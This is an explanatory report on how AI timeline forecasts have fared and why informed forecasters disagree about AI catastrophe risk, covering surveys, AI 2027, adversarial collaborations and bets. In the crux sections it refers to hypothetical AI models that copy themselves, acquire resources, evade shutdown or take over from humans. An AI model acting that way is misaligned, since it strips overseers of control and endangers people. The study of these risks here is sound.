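Surveys of researchers cover far more people but are harder to score. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received responses from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of the responses. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at those conferences.

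AI Impacts surveys asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Forecasters who can predict which way they will next revise a forecast should revise it now, so a long run of moves in one direction suggests that they were revising too slowly. Three moves are too few to count as a long run, because if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

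The bigger difficulty is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for what sounds like nearly the same achievement. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Until someone explains it, "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2042" is a shaky claim to test against events or base a policy on.

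The survey also asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, the median respondent expected this in about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that AI had solved such a problem, though mathematicians could take years to confirm it. If the proof stands, the median forecast was almost three decades too late. Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast would get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score doesn't measure how well the experts predicted the timing, since it would be the same if the problem were solved in 2039.

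### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd drew these comparisons together in October 2026 and ranked the forecasters. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that what company leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. He also lists his own errors, including a forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 32% by the end of 2026, a level AI passed a year early.

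His figures mostly match their sources, with two exceptions. He gives the LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53%, whereas the institute gives 33%, though both numbers exceed the panel's forecast. He also writes that most forecasters expected a time horizon of three hours and that AI reached it in April, but the median expert's forecast was 3.4 hours and METR posted the result in May. Neither discrepancy changes his conclusion, though the second weakens one of his examples.

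"Almost everyone" is too strong, however. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and their benchmark forecasts were rather accurate. The organisers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
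| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

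A group that expected fast progress predicted two of the five benchmark results almost exactly and overestimated another. It made its worst errors on questions other than benchmarks, underestimating revenue by nearly half and expecting about three times as much public concern as there was.

The same people also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of about 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to draw firm conclusions from, and a fourth became unanswerable when OpenAI dropped the category. The weapons forecast failed because many respondents looked for models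 that could invent new threats and overlooked the help models could give beginners.

### Grading AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo already had a good forecasting record when he started on *AI 2027*. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the next five years, and Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but he does list misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to limit chip exports in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. AI propaganda was also less widespread than he feared.

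*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions that its writers could grade it themselves. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario and concluded that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 21 months between publication in April 2025 and the start of 2027 would become 32, and the explosive progress that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

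The individual results behind the 65% varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate.

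In August 2026 the same group graded the scenario again and put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. This may overstate the improvement, because the two grades don't measure quite the same thing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the graders removed older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which covered the disappointing SWE-bench score. They had good reason to focus on current quantities.

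The graders also reported some clear misses. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not done so. Leading American companies were less secure against their own AI agents and hackers than in the scenario. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although the graders wondered whether they had chosen a bad survey to measure it.

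Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also changed their own forecasts. The AI Futures Project has published their median dates for the arrival of AGI, by which they mean TED-AI.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 (Lifland), December 2022 (Kokotajlo) | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | 2028 | 2031 |
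| July 2025 (Lifland), August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Nobody in the project had been confident of 2027, though several newspapers presented the later dates as a retreat from a confident prediction of that year. The newspapers compared the year that the project's writers once thought most likely with a new median or model output, and some attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's settings.

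*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then shifted the AGI medians back toward earlier dates, by about a year and a half. It also tracks an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

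Most of their reasons were new measurements, which had persuaded them that time horizons were doubling about every four months. One reason was closer to an impression. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his estimated pace, so perhaps a third of his revision came from this judgement.

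By August, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They then also made explicit that these dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a point on which they had previously been unclear. Part of any difference from their earlier dates could therefore reflect a change in the question. (They moved their dates earlier again in November.)

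A forecaster who follows the evidence should sometimes move a predicted date later and sometimes earlier. These forecasters did both within a year, giving reasons each time, so such changes don't prove that the forecasts are worthless, though critics sometimes treat them as proof. The wide uncertainty is a better reason to criticize the forecasts. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070, so very little that happens in the next few years could show that forecast to be wrong.

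### Wrong inputs and wrong models

A projection can be wrong because its model was bad or because someone gave a good model the wrong inputs. Climate researchers have a method for telling these apart. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examines old projections of global warming. The modellers had to guess future emissions, which depend more on politics and economics than on physics.

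Hausfather and his colleagues therefore compared both the warming and the warming per unit of forcing in each projection with what was observed over the same years. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. Suppose a model projected 1 °C of warming from 2 units of forcing, but forcing rose by only 1.5 units and the world warmed by 0.75 °C. The projected warming was a third too high, but the model was right about how much warming each unit of forcing causes, since both ratios are 0.5 °C per unit.

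The same method helps with the part of *AI 2027* that looked worst in the first grading, its forecast of how much AI would speed up research on AI software. The graders call this speed-up "uplift", and an uplift of 2 means the work goes twice as fast. Uplift was well behind what the scenario had forecast by the date of the grading.

The error came largely from the starting value. *AI 2027* came out before METR published its trial of AI coding tools, in which experienced open-source developers took longer with the tools than without them. The AI Futures Project has said that this is why its estimate of uplift for early 2025 was too high, and that uplift in late 2025 was about where the group had thought it was at the start of the year. One of the graders wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts, a website about AI, that the poor mark mostly reflected this change in the level of uplift, and much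 less a change in how fast it was growing. The dates were therefore wrong, but the assumed growth rate still holds so far.

Computing power, another input, grew mostly as predicted, so a shortage of it can't explain slow progress on SWE-bench. The forecast of time horizons missed for a third reason, an error in a graph that the forecasters had shared. METR's 80% horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace from a correct run of their model, so the model itself predicted the pace well.

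We can set up the same test in advance for the group's newer forecast. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

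Changing only the starting value for uplift moves the forecast date. METR's latest study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. Starting from 4, the average Anthropic's employees reported in an internal survey, moves it to September 2027. If May 2028 passes without an Automated Coder, a fair grader would first check the actual uplift in August 2026, and then whether it doubled every five months.

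Climate researchers have a great advantage because they can estimate past forcing without consulting the people who made the projection. Estimates of uplift range from almost nothing to fourfold, and AI forecasters choose among them partly by their own judgement, so someone could rescue almost any model by changing an input after the fact. Such a correction is convincing only if the new input comes from somebody else's measurement, or if the forecasters agreed beforehand how they would measure it.

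### Forecasts that came too early

The heads of AI companies have made some conspicuously bad forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth miss was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The fifth forecast, of an Olympiad gold medal, was correct. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so its success rate of one in five doesn't show how often company leaders are right.

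Some of these verdicts depend on how the forecasts are interpreted. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast "mostly false" and adds that the uneven abilities of AI systems make it hard to judge. A grader who looked only at programming, where agents spread quickly in 2025, would rate Altman's forecast higher. When a forecaster doesn't say what would count as the forecast coming true, supporters and critics can both claim to have been right.

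Scoring a forecast by its deadline doesn't measure how far off its timing was. The same collection records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, and the forecast scores 0.36. If OpenAI's proof of September 2026 holds up, though, an AI solved such a problem about nine months after his deadline, which makes his forecast a much better guide than that of the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey, who expected this to take until about 2054.

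One major forecast, Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, is still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the prediction precise enough to test and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The writer still gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had named intermediate milestones.

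### Caution that has held so far

Cautious forecasters have been right about the wider economy. Todd concedes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. At the end of 2025, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help, which was more than the 4% most had predicted but still a small share. Even *AI 2027* predicted, correctly, that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users in 2025.

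This success deserves credit, but it is weaker evidence for late AGI dates than it might seem. Todd, who saw a significant chance of AGI by 2030, had also written that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. The success does count against anyone who expected mass unemployment by now. Employment and GDP also usually change slowly, so a forecast of no change tends to score well on them until a year of large change, when it fails badly.

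Revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than superforecasters expected. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Sales can grow this fast while the effect on national statistics stays small, because $100 billion is a tiny fraction of the world economy. Both sides can therefore cite a correct forecast about how useful AI has become.

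### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

Accuracy on the tournament's early questions did not show whose forecasts to trust on later ones, although the organisers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

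The survey of 421 forecasters also found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Skill at near-term forecasting may still be useful for long-term questions, despite these results. The tournament had only 38 settled questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and its participants differed little in accuracy, so a modest connection could have gone unnoticed. But neither the superforecasters' misses on mathematics nor their past accuracy on other questions is enough to establish whether their low estimates of extinction risk are right. No benchmark forecast tests a person's judgement of the later steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether safeguards will fail.

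Given these misses, a reader who sees a new superforecaster median for next year's score on a benchmark has good reason to expect a higher result, but should be more hesitant to apply the same correction to a GDP forecast.

Better evidence will take years to arrive. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists some of his long-range questions about borders and nuclear weapons, and he could not fully score the answers until 2022. The tournament's next questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is so little evidence that the two groups could go on disagreeing much as before.

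## What informed forecasters disagree about

To settle an argument about the year 2100 before then, the two sides need a **crux**, a question whose answer would bring them closer together and, preferably, will be known soon. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid two opposed groups to spend two months looking for cruxes.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes its project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to establish what would change their minds. The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the institute's 2022 tournament and had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew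 the field, all of whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10%.

Everyone forecast the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its economic output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading essays that argue for taking AI risk seriously, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with a member of the other group. Each had to summarize the other's view and then suggest cruxes. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

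The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of this small convergence came from events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered theirs because policymakers and the public had started to respond to AI risk. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate to correct a typo.

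Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides kept disagreeing. When the institute asked participants for the other side's best arguments, their answers closely matched the ones that side gave. Some still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people can summarize an argument without fully understanding it. But these participants had spent far longer on each other's arguments than most people in the public dispute ever will.

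### Measuring a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of most of these questions, estimating the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated the risk if the answer was no from those two numbers and the participant's overall estimate of the risk.

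They then calculated each question's **value of information**, which is how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove. We can write the uncertainty about an event with probability p as

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the question, the value of information is

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not-C) × H(P(U | not-C))]

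Dividing by H(P(U)) gives a percentage of the maximum, which only an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen could provide.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a woman who puts the risk at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Most of us would call that a substantial change of mind, but it scores only 2% of the maximum. Low scores on this scale are therefore not as bad as they seem.

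A second measure, the **value of discrimination**, is how much closer two people's estimates should be once they know the answer to a question. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%. They agree that the risk is 90% if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and very small if it doesn't, but the first gives the explosion a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Whether the explosion happens is a nearly perfect crux, because knowing the answer in 2030 would resolve almost all of their disagreement.

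One of the project's best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The table shows median answers to six of the questions. Before taking any of them into account, the concerned group's median risk estimate was 25% and the sceptics' median was 0.1%.

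| By 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities above | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
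| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

(Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values.)

The sceptics did say that a "yes" from METR would worry them, and it would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but they thought it very unlikely. Their low estimates partly required them to think so. If a sceptic at 0.1% gave more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate would already have to be above 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate can't expect to become much more worried without contradicting herself, so a small expected change isn't a sign of a closed mind.

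The two groups would also learn from different things. For the concerned group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether the alignment researchers would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would. This makes some sense because a respected colleague who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence, but it is an awkward crux because someone has to change their mind first. Paul Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That is a claim about capability, so it doesn't settle whether he will change his mind about the risk, but he still sounds concerned.

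Several popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe on learning that the US economy had grown at 4% a year, or that the government had started requiring tests of AI systems before release. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, but neither group's estimate of catastrophe depended much on the answer. This year's mathematical results will therefore probably not settle the argument about catastrophe.

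These results come from 22 people chosen because they disagreed, so they don't show how common either view is. The sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters and the concerned participants were all specialists, which makes the effects of opinion and profession hard to separate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, also recommended or approved many of the concerned participants. With so few people, most of the ranking of cruxes could be due to chance. Participants considered each question separately, so nobody knows how much several surprises at once would have changed their views.

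### A longer view

The groups' forecasts were much closer over the long term. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was, within a thousand years, to cause extinction, halve the human population or make most people's lives miserable (an average well-being below 4 out of 10). The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned participants put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

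The two groups also expected similar technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that the economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the concerned group gave 43%.

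Most of these sceptics expected AI to surpass people within the century but thought this would change the world slowly. Showing them another capable AI system gives them evidence for something they already believed.

### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many AI experts doubt that AI poses an existential risk because they haven't read much about it. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

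Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

The first group knew less about safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival, well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

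This is weak support for Field's explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random and found no clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes' reading is little exposure, but the institute's sceptics had far more and still ended at 0.12%. Ignorance may explain why some experts dismiss the subject, but it doesn't explain why people who have studied it disagree.

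Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded him. The answers also show that people use words like "concerned" loosely. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

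### What people argue about on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, first posted December 2025, revised September 2026) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The researchers used several language models to break the guests' arguments into conclusions and premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and had the models find where each pair's reasoning first diverged.

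For existential risk, they compared 7,526 pairs of arguments with contradictory conclusions. The table shows the sources of the disagreements and how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

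The remaining 4% or so of disagreements were about definitions.

Yann LeCun thinks the dangers of AI are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether humanity could recover from a serious failure.

The mix of disagreements was different in debates on other subjects. In debates about jobs, nearly half of the disagreements were about forecasts. In debates about AI companions, values and definitions mattered more, although that sample was too small to be sure.

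Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and most of the pairs never spoke to each other. The method also depends heavily on the language models' judgement. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models supplied. Speakers left values unstated more often than any other type of premise. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against summaries that language models had also written. I trust the rough order of the table more than its exact figures.

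### Sorting the causes

Informed people could disagree because they reason from different precedents, expect different obstacles, define things differently or have different values. The evidence is strongest that they expect different obstacles. The institute's two groups expected equally capable AI by 2100 but disagreed enormously about what would follow. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard and that society would respond to warnings. Causal claims were also the largest category on the podcast.

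The two groups probably also disagree because they started from different precedents, though the evidence for this is what participants wrote, not a measurement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These precedents give very different priors, and there is no rule for choosing which one applies to AI. The concerned group also put more weight on long theoretical arguments, as their answers about alignment show. A theoretical solution to alignment would have cut their median estimate from 25% to 2% and left the sceptics' estimate unchanged.

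Different definitions explain much of the confusion about published dates, but they explain little of this dispute because everyone in the institute's project used the same definition of catastrophe. The choice of definition did affect the size of the gap. When the institute asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

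The role of values in the disagreement is the hardest to judge. Koçak and colleagues read the institute's project as independent confirmation that the dispute isn't mainly moral, which goes a little far because none of the four explanations the institute set out to test was about moral values. Its participants do seem to have cared about the same things, and one sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." But values can shape beliefs without anyone stating them. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon were more likely to think we could always turn a bad AI off. A single survey can't show whether they want it soon because they think it's controllable, or the reverse.

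### AI 2027 and "normal technology"

The best-known dispute about obstacles is between the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products companies build on it, such as an AI code editor, and from the spread of those products. People have to adopt a product and, later, change how they work. Each stage takes time, and a better model shortens only some of them. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a comparison of the two views, lists regulatory, practical and economic roadblocks on the way.

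The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, the first of six claims it disputes.

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They described their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk that November.

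They agreed on 11 points, including that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expect AI to be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people. They think the results would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

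They disagreed about how strong AGI would be developed. *AI 2027* predicts that automated AI research will speed progress up sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can build strong AGI in a laboratory because it has to learn from real-world use, which limits the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

Record benchmark scores have done little to settle the argument because both sides had said in advance that such scores were possible. The scores are therefore about as likely under one view as the other (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A better test would measure whether automated research speeds up progress when real-world use doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI).

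Part of the agreement no longer holds. In November 2025 everyone thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". A year later Kokotajlo thought AI better than any human expert would more likely than not arrive before 2029.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo gave that opinion in a discussion with Ege Erdil, a researcher known for expecting slower progress. Patel, who hosted the discussion on 27 November, had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%.

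Kokotajlo and Erdil both said that the difference between them is not huge, and they are right. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. Evidence would need a ratio of about 200 to move the institute's median sceptic from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%. Kokotajlo and Erdil also agreed that society needs a serious plan whichever of them is right.

Erdil's median date for US growth above 5% was around 2055 to 2060 in an earlier conversation, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. His median for full automation is now 2040. Full automation is surely the harder milestone, so his dates seem to have moved at least 15 years earlier. He still expects a long delay between impressive AI and the automation of everything.

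Someone can take the obstacles seriously and still expect superintelligence soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects it by 2030, although he has long argued that AI models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities.

Kokotajlo and Erdil's second crux was how well future AIs, far more numerous and capable than people, would treat us, and how much comfort to take from the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice.

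### What bets can test

A bet makes people state exactly what they expect and gives them a financial reason to be honest. Suppose Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that the explosion happens before 2029, and Erdil thinks there is a 20% chance. Both should want to trade a contract that pays $1 if it does, at any price between 20 and 50 cents. If Kokotajlo buys the contract from Erdil for 35 cents, each expects to make 15 cents.

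First they would have to agree on what counts as "more competent than any human expert" and who decides, which is often harder than agreeing on a price. The METR question in the institute's project required an AI to evade shutdown "in the wild". That could mean renting servers and keeping spare copies running, or breaking into well-defended computing clusters, which is much harder. A forecaster who gave 1% might have had the harder task in mind, and one who gave 25% might have been thinking of the easier one.

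An informal promise to change one's mind has the same weakness. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has said that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. It was a good promise, but without a list of tasks and a pass mark, two honest people could disagree about whether a product met his condition.

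Even a clear result may be weak evidence of who has the better understanding. An explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo's figure over Erdil's by 2.5 to 1, and no explosion by then would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. More questions would help only if the two sides differ on them. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If he is right, his forecast will have been more accurate than those of people who expect less of AI, but this will be little evidence against Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in the same year.

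Another problem with bets on catastrophe is that nobody can collect after extinction. The usual remedy is for the sceptic to pay now and for the worried person to pay back more if the world survives. Based on the institute's final medians, and ignoring interest, a worried person who receives $100 today should be willing to repay up to $125 in 2100, and the sceptic should accept anything above $100.12. The difference is about 0.3% a year over 74 years. Any ordinary interest rate would be much larger than that, so the two would really be betting on interest rates.

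A bet also can't directly settle what would have happened if people had acted differently. If governments pause AI development and no disaster follows, one side will say that the pause worked and the other that there was never any danger.

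## Why the same evidence moves forecasters by different amounts

On 5 November 2026, METR reported findings from its staff's eleven-week study of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. People reacted differently to the same public text. Within a week the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, while Zvi Mowshowitz said he had changed his mind only a little. Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, first endorsed the findings and later argued that people were reacting too strongly.

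### Three claims in one report

METR's report combines an observation, an attribution and an outlook.

The AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years of its earlier progress in one year.

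The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't cover every reasonable way of analysing the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

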